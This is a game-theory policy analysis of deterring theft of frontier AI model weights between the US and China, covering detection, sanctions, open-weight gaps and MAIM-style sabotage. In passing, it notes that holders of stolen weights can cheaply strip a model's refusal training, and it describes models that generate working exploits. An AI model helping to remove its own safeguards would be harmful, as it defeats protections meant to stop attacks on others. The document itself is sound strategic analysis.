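Suppose the United States would notice half of all thefts and could trace half of those to the right government with enough confidence to act. It would then punish 25 per cent of thefts. If China's δ is 0.9, that is just enough when the delay is two years, about the time between the Chinese contractors' intrusions at the energy laboratories and the seizure of their domains. If China's δ is 0.75, 25 per cent is too little even if the United States discovers those thefts within six months.

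Thefts for private use may be much harder to find. If the United States noticed only a fifth of them and traced half of those, it would punish 10 per cent. At a δ of 0.9, that is slightly too few to deter theft, however quickly the punishment came.

All these figures assume permanent punishment. Under tit for tat, the victim must catch about 74 per cent of breaches at a δ of 0.9, even without delay. There is no public evidence that a government could catch that share of weight thefts.

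The table also suggests that discovering thefts quickly matters more when the rival is impatient. If the rival cares a good deal about the future, the victim can make up for slow discovery by catching slightly more thefts. But with a less patient rival, at a δ of 0.75, cutting the delay from a year to six months halves the share of thefts the victim has to catch. A company that waits six months before telling its government about a theft could therefore undo much of the gain from better detection.

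## Does each side have as much to lose?

The threat of retaliation in kind helps to protect spy satellites, but it would do little to protect American AI models from China. American developers keep their leading models closed, while many of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can already download those models for free, so a threat to steal them would not deter China.

### A follower with nothing to steal

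Suppose a follower that publishes its models gets 1 point a round by holding back and 3 by stealing the leader's closed models. If the leader retaliates by copying the follower's models, the follower loses nothing, because it was already giving them away. Over time, holding back is worth 1/(1 − δ) and stealing is worth 3/(1 − δ).

Stealing is therefore worth three times as much as restraint at any δ. The threshold for permanent punishment was (T − R)/(T − P). Here T and P are both 3 and R is 1, so the denominator is zero and no discount factor is high enough to stop a government from stealing, even if it cares as much about the next century as about this year.

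The leader has to threaten a loss in some other field. Suppose a theft brings a penalty worth s points, such as trade sanctions, with probability q. Stealing is then worth 3 − qs a round on average, and the follower holds back only if this is no more than 1, so

q × s ≥ 2.

| Chance that a theft is punished (q) | Smallest penalty that deters it (s) |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 2.5 |
| 40 per cent | 5 |
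| 25 per cent | 8 |
| 10 per cent | 20 |

If the victim can punish 40% of thefts (q = 0.4), the penalty has to be at least 5 points to deter the follower, or two and a half times what the follower gains by stealing. If the penalty arrives two rounds late and the discount factor δ is 0.9, it has to be at least about 6.2 points. If the penalty is immediate but the victim can punish only one theft in ten, it has to be at least ten times the gain.

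### How far behind the open models are

The follower in this example wants to steal because it is behind. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, which combines many tests of ability. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on short tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the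 network result weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks. It also warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that the best open model trailed by six to seven months on cyber tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broader set of tests. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

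These figures all compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, though the open models tested were Chinese. They also suggest a second asymmetry. Even if Chinese developers closed all their models, an American thief would mostly obtain abilities that American models had several months earlier.

### What Chinese developers keep secret

Even when Chinese companies publish a model's weights, they generally keep their training data, data-preparation software and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). These could be worth stealing, especially since Chinese developers have learned to train good models with fewer chips. But they are training methods, and a limit on stealing them is harder to define.

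The Chinese government evidently thinks its companies have something to lose. On 16 October 2026 it proposed requiring export licences for the weights, source code and training technology of the most advanced models, such as those with at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models that large since mid-2024. The draft does not cover technology that is already public, and the government promised streamlined procedures for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore keep publishing their models.

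Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed. According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Alibaba first launched a major model without open weights in September 2025 and released three more within three days the following spring. Z.ai also announced a closed model that spring. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explains that the companies are doing this because they need to make money and have far less investment behind them than their American rivals.

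Alibaba then partly reversed course. In August it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). But it kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed (Stan, 16 November 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

If more companies do this, the threat to steal in return will begin to work. Suppose the follower now loses ℓ points a round when the leader steals from it too. Mutual theft is then worth 3 − ℓ to the follower instead of 3, and the threshold for permanent punishment becomes

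δ ≥ 2/ℓ.

If ℓ is 4, restraint needs a δ of at least 1/2. If ℓ is 2.5, it needs at least 0.8, and if ℓ is 2 or less, no δ is enough. So for restraint to hold, China has to lose more from American theft than it gains from its own, not just have some secrets. That is unlikely while its models are behind.

American hackers could hurt a company like Alibaba by publishing its stolen weights, because customers could then use the model without paying Alibaba. But this would also give a capable model to everyone, including criminals.

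### What American companies publish and borrow

American companies publish models too, but usually not their best. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores them at 141 and 150, a wider gap than the average between the best open and best closed models. Google also publishes its Gemma models but keeps its leading Gemini models closed.

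Chinese open models are more widely used than American ones. Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures come from Hugging Face's own report, as described in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis which found that 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on the platform in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

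It is harder to say how much American companies depend on these models. The coding tool Cursor clearly does. A partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80 per cent use Chinese models (Thorbecke, *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*). Jordamøn reports this as 80 per cent of American start-ups, which is a much broader claim, because the original estimate excludes start-ups that use only closed models and companies that did not pitch to the firm.

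Beijing was already complaining on 27 July that American companies had trained on the output of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data* (2026). At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

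But Chinese developers often allow such copying, so it is not clear that China would give anything up to prevent it. The copying does mean that American companies would lose something if China stopped publishing models. Beijing could threaten to stop publication, and the proposed export licences might let it carry out the threat. But it could not take back the models that Americans have already downloaded, and it would cut off its own companies' main route to foreign users.

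### Sanctions, chips and minerals

Since the United States cannot easily retaliate in kind, it would probably answer a theft with economic measures. One is the Entity List, which bars American suppliers from selling certain technology to listed foreign organisations without a licence. By September 2025, the government had put more than a thousand Chinese companies on its control lists. That month it extended the restrictions to any subsidiary at least half owned by a listed company. *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* (Liu, 2025) reports that China's commerce ministry called this "extremely malicious". In November, the United States suspended the new rule for a year as part of a trade truce.

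Restrictions on computing power could hurt China's AI developers more. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre abroad will use their chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get approval. The rules also tighten licensing for chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*.

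This could be a heavy penalty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The penalty would also limit the value of stolen weights, since a thief needs chips to run them.

China can respond by restricting mineral exports. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates quoted in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, after President Trump announced new tariffs. These measures helped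 make the United States back down, and China suspended many of them after Trump and Xi agreed on the truce.

Each government can also close its market. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China could shut out American companies in return, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the loss would fall on companies uninvolved in the dispute.

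The truce included a "tacit understanding" that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting its minerals (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026). This shows that the two governments can trade restraint in one field for restraint in another, even though their vulnerabilities differ.

It also shows how easily such an arrangement comes under strain. American officials had complained that Chinese magnets were arriving too slowly. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the November chip rules went against understandings between the two leaders. Each side could therefore accuse the other of breaking the bargain.

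China did not immediately retaliate by restricting minerals. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban, but only until 27 January 2027, whereas the original suspension had lasted a year. It may have been forgiving a breach, or keeping its threat ready for the next round of talks. It may also have thought that restricting minerals would be too strong a response. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, wanted Beijing to negotiate instead, and the article adds that new controls on rare earths would end the truce.

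China's leverage may not last. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed within ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. Even if he was too optimistic, new mines and factories would gradually weaken China's leverage.

### What is the penalty for?

A penalty deters theft only if the thief expects to avoid it by not stealing. The November chip rules give China little reason to expect that. They were meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models, according to AP's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rules came days after the head of Nvidia resigned amid a scandal over suspected chip smuggling, and two months after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. China cannot tell from the rules whether ending distillation,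 smuggling or anything else would get them lifted.

The earlier example can include this uncertainty. Suppose the United States imposes the same penalty with probability f even when China holds back. Holding back is then worth 1 − fs and stealing is worth 3 − qs, so restraint pays only if

(q − f) × s ≥ 2.

If q is 0.4, the penalty has to be 5 points when f is zero, 8 when f is 0.15 and 20 when f is 0.3. If China thinks the penalty is equally likely whether or not it steals, no penalty is large enough. Any restriction the United States imposes for other reasons can therefore weaken its threat against theft, unless the United States can add a penalty that China would avoid by not stealing.

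China has also said it would not accept such penalties as a fair response. On 9 September its commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). If the United States expects to lose its gallium supply for punishing a theft, it may let some thefts pass. That lowers q, the chance that a theft is punished and not just detected. If the United States does punish a theft, China may see the punishment as a new attack on its industry and retaliate, even though the United States thinks the matter is settled. Schelling's warning about answering an attack in a different place applies here.

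The United States could reduce the confusion by saying in advance which penalty it would impose for copying weights and what would end it, and by using that penalty for nothing else. Sanctions on the company that used the stolen model would be easier to understand than a restriction on every Chinese company. But there may be no such company if an intelligence agency keeps the model for itself. Even if there is one, adding it to a list that already names so many Chinese companies for other reasons would be a poor way to send a specific message.

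### Dangers that both countries share

The two governments may still share a risk, because criminals and terrorists could use powerful AI against either of them. In The Wire China, the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that this makes open-weight models a promising subject for cooperation. A serious incident could turn the public in both countries against open models, which both governments want to encourage. Each side can also download and test the other's open models, so neither has to rely on trust.

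American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue make a similar case. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposes common safety guidelines, so that criminals cannot turn to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. He also suggests sharing information about people who misuse models. Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, calls preventing such misuse a matter of shared national security. Michael O'Hanlon, another participant, is less hopeful, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make weapons easier to monitor.

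The Chinese government has at least made the argument in public. It cited misuse by non-state actors as one reason for its proposed export licences, though the licences would also protect Chinese companies' commercial secrets. Loke and Casper themselves warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons against each other.

This shared interest could discourage weight theft if the thief feared losing control of its copy. Suppose a stolen model had a 5 per cent chance of reaching criminals. The follower would hold back if it expected to lose at least 40 points from such a leak, since 5 per cent of 40 equals the 2 points it gains by stealing. It would hold back whatever the United States did, so this would be Harmony rather than reciprocity.

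But theft creates this danger only if the model then leaks, and a government that trusts its own security may think the risk is small. Criminals can also already get much of what they need from published models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A leaked frontier model would be more dangerous, but perhaps only for the months until open models caught up.

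The common interest is therefore a better basis for a narrower limit than for a ban on theft. Both governments have reason to guard any powerful model they hold, including a stolen one, and not to publish it or pass it on. China could keep to that limit while running a stolen American model on its own computers.

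## Would one theft be worth the end of cooperation?

Sanctions, mineral bans and retaliatory thefts all come after a breach, so they deter only a government that will still care about them when they arrive. The formulas so far assume that one round leaves the stakes of the next roughly unchanged. If a single stolen model could settle the contest, the thief might gladly give up all future cooperation.

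### When the gain outlasts the punishment

Suppose State A steals a model and gets T in that round. With probability p, the model then brings A a lasting advantage worth W points a round. Otherwise State B punishes A permanently, and A gets P a round. The first round has a weight of 1 − δ in A's long-run average and all later rounds together have a weight of δ, so A holds back if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[pW + (1 − p)P].

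Solving for p gives

p ≤ [R − (1 − δ)T − δP] / [δ(W − P)].

The table shows the highest p, the chance of a lasting advantage, at which A still holds back. At δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs, this limit is 1.6/3.6, or 0.44, if W is 5, meaning that A does as well in every later round as it did in the round of the theft. If W is 10, the limit is 0.20.

| δ | W = 5 | W = 10 | W = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
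| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 15% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 21% | 10% |
| Almost 1 | 50% | 22% | 11% |

Patience stops discouraging theft near the bottom of the table. A patient government minds permanent punishment more than an impatient one does, but it also values a permanent lead more. If W is 10 and A thinks it has a one-in-four chance of winning such a lead, it will steal no matter how much it cares about the future.

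The advantage may also wear off. Suppose the theft is certain to succeed, but A gets W for only a few rounds afterwards before permanent punishment begins. At δ = 0.9, restraint survives if an advantage of 5 points lasts up to five further rounds, or if an advantage of 10 points lasts up to two. An advantage of 20 points ends restraint even if it lasts only one round.

### How long a stolen model stays ahead

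Most estimates put open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind closed ones, so anyone can soon download a model about as good as a stolen one. If each round lasts half a year, even an eight-month advantage ends during the first round after the theft. At δ = 0.9, restraint could survive an advantage of that length if W were 10, but not if it were 20.

By then the owner probably has a better model, and a thief that wants to keep up has to break in again. Each new theft gives the victim another chance to catch the thief, so the two governments are still playing a repeated game.

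A thief also needs chips, which the American rules of November 2026 made harder for Chinese companies to rent. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan assumes that a developer has to quadruple the computing power it uses for research to double the speed of that research. If so, a thief with the same model as its owner but a quarter of the computing power would do AI research at half the owner's speed. The thief would catch up on the day of the theft and then start to fall behind again.

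### A model that does AI research

A stolen model might not age in this way if it could build its own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" and think a country that achieved it could leap further ahead of rivals that had been only months behind. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

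Forecasts of how fast this would happen vary widely. Gan cites 2026 forecasts from the AI Futures Project for the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles, at the slow end, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the progress takes about three months, so a lead of a few months would matter far more near the end than at the beginning.

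There is better evidence that a new model can bring a large but brief advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this to mean that one company can now produce offensive cyber capability on an industrial scale. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote that section. Anthropic gave defenders access first, so a hostile government would have had to steal the model and use it before defenders fixed the flaws. After that, the copy would have been much less useful.

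Nobody has yet shown that one model can give a state a permanent lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is unclear whether this will ever be possible, because the leading state would also have to make itself safe enough from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. But p and W in the formula are the thief's beliefs, so a government that wrongly expects a decisive prize will still steal. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, and they want the United States to become more resilient instead of racing. If rivals expected this to reduce W from 10 to 5, the highest p at which they would still hold back would more than double.

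Stealing the leader's model is more likely to help a follower catch up than to put it ahead, but a follower may steal to avoid losing. Suppose A is the follower and expects that, if it holds back, B will with probability h gain a decisive lead after this round and leave A with nothing from then on. At δ = 0.9, holding back is worth 30 − 27h points to A in total. If stealing prevents B's victory but leads to permanent punishment, it is worth 5 + 9 = 14 points. A will therefore steal if it thinks h is above 59 per cent, even if it has no hope of winning.

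*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of losing control of such a model may not give either side a reason to be careful. In a nuclear standoff, the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive, because a state that waits is fairly safe. In the paper's model of a race to build AI as capable as people, waiting does not protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes, so the expected damage has no effect on when either side deploys its system.

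### A pause that runs out of time

An agreement can fail even without a theft if the time to respond to cheating becomes too short. Gan's model shows how this could happen when two rival powers pause frontier AI development but continue safety research.

In his main example, the follower is six months behind when both countries stop. If it secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader has this long, called the response window, to discover the breach and restart its own work. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up sooner. The window shrinks to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

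A shorter window requires more monitoring. If monitoring would reveal a secret programme m times a month on average, the programme escapes notice for w months with probability e^(−mw). The follower holds back if R is at least as good as the gamble between T, if nobody notices, and P, if the leader finds out in time. This requires

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] / w.

Gan sets T at 3.2, R at 2.5 and P at 1, so the logarithm is 0.383. Monitoring takes 27m points from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains from a mutual pause, so m can be at most 0.0556. The two limits on m are equal when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. In the example, the window shrinks to this length in month 18.9. After that, the necessary monitoring would take more points from each country than it gains from the pause.

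The date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the pause from beginning. The pause also cannot begin if the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and strategic control, which help determine the payoffs.

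Overtaking the leader may not be decisive either. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated throughout a 36-month pause and drew no response would move ahead, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it as a weapon.

Gan models a pause, not theft, but a thief that copied the leader's weights during the pause would not need 12 months to catch up. By his measure, the response window would be zero. Two countries that agreed to pause would therefore need to protect their weights as well as count each other's chips.

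### Promising not to use an advantage

A leader could try to reassure the follower that losing would not be a disaster. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They want to prevent a rival from attacking the United States out of fear, but the same fear could lead a rival to steal.

The central difficulty is that a promise made now has to hold after the balance of power has changed. States usually punish broken promises in later dealings, but a dominant state may not care how others deal with it. Its government may also change, or the same officials may want more once they have more power.

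Spending money to show good intentions does not solve the problem. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it was still vulnerable, so it would be willing to spend just as much. Patell and Guest think it is more promising for the United States to put at risk something it would lose only if it broke its word. It could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, that country could seize or destroy the chips. But a government about to dominate the world might consider the chips a small loss, or take them back by force.

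Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable, and a rival could not easily check them. Anyone with the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse, at little expense, so a thief could use a stolen copy for attacks that the owner had promised it would refuse to help with.

Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very hard if rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but easier if they are unsure. Even partial confidence in a promise can help. Suppose A is sure that B will win, and B promises to leave A with 2 points a round instead of none. At δ = 0.9, A still prefers not to steal if it thinks B is at least 61 per cent likely to keep its word.

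### Sabotage instead of punishment

If punishment would come too late, a state could try to stop its rival from using what it has gained. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens their survival, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, states should hesitate to start such projects. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that MAIM relies on acting first rather than retaliating, and that it can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

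The same threat would reduce p in the case of theft. Suppose a stolen model would give A a lasting advantage half the time, worth 10 points a round. If B could disable A's project in about 60 per cent of those cases and leave A with P, the chance of success, p, would fall to 20 per cent, at which restraint can still hold when δ = 0.9. But B would have to find the project first, and A might respond to the sabotage with an attack of its own.

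Critics doubt that such threats would be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. He also warned that autonomous AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that deterrence can work with vague red lines, as it does for cyberattacks on the American power grid.

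*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

MAIM also complicates the defence of model weights. Its supporters advise states not to protect their projects against sabotage so heavily that a rival sees this as a drastic escalation. Many of the same measures also protect against theft, so a government that suddenly secured its laboratories only to stop theft might look as if it were preparing to win the AI race.

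### When spying reassures

A ban on stealing models could be harmful if theft and spying keep rivals calm. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They offer no evidence for this, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of expert opinion on how likely preventive conflict is. But the same logic applies to the example of the follower that steals to avoid losing. If it can no longer steal and expects to lose everything, it may try something more harmful than theft.

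States also misjudge rivals they cannot see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and might order needless sabotage. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and miss a rival's progress, as when DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, which helped each judge what the other was doing.

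The same article warns that spying to monitor a rival is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get ahead. Copying weights is usually the second. A government worried about a breakthrough needs to know about its rival's next training run, chips and plans, and the weights of a finished model reveal little about these. It can look for that information without taking the model. A copy would help it test what an unreleased model could do to its own networks, which might reassure it, but the owner might be alarmed because it could not know whether the thief would stop at testing.

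### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also think verification is almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. Finally, they argue that China gains from any rule that slows everyone down because it is behind.

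Some of this does not apply to a tacit limit on theft. It would not slow American developers, and no American court would enforce it, so the United States could abandon the limit as soon as it caught China cheating. China's motives would also differ, because a ban on copying weights protects the country that is ahead. If China accepts only rules that give it an advantage, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, it would be more likely to refuse this one than to propose it. Their warning about cheating remains strong, since an undetected theft would leave the United States observing the limit alone.

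They would rather deny China the chips, manufacturing tools and expertise that advanced AI requires. This would make a stolen model less useful, but it could also convince China that it cannot win the race by fair means, giving it more reason to steal. The United States and its allies may not control these supplies for long enough to avoid this problem. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of this control at five to ten years.
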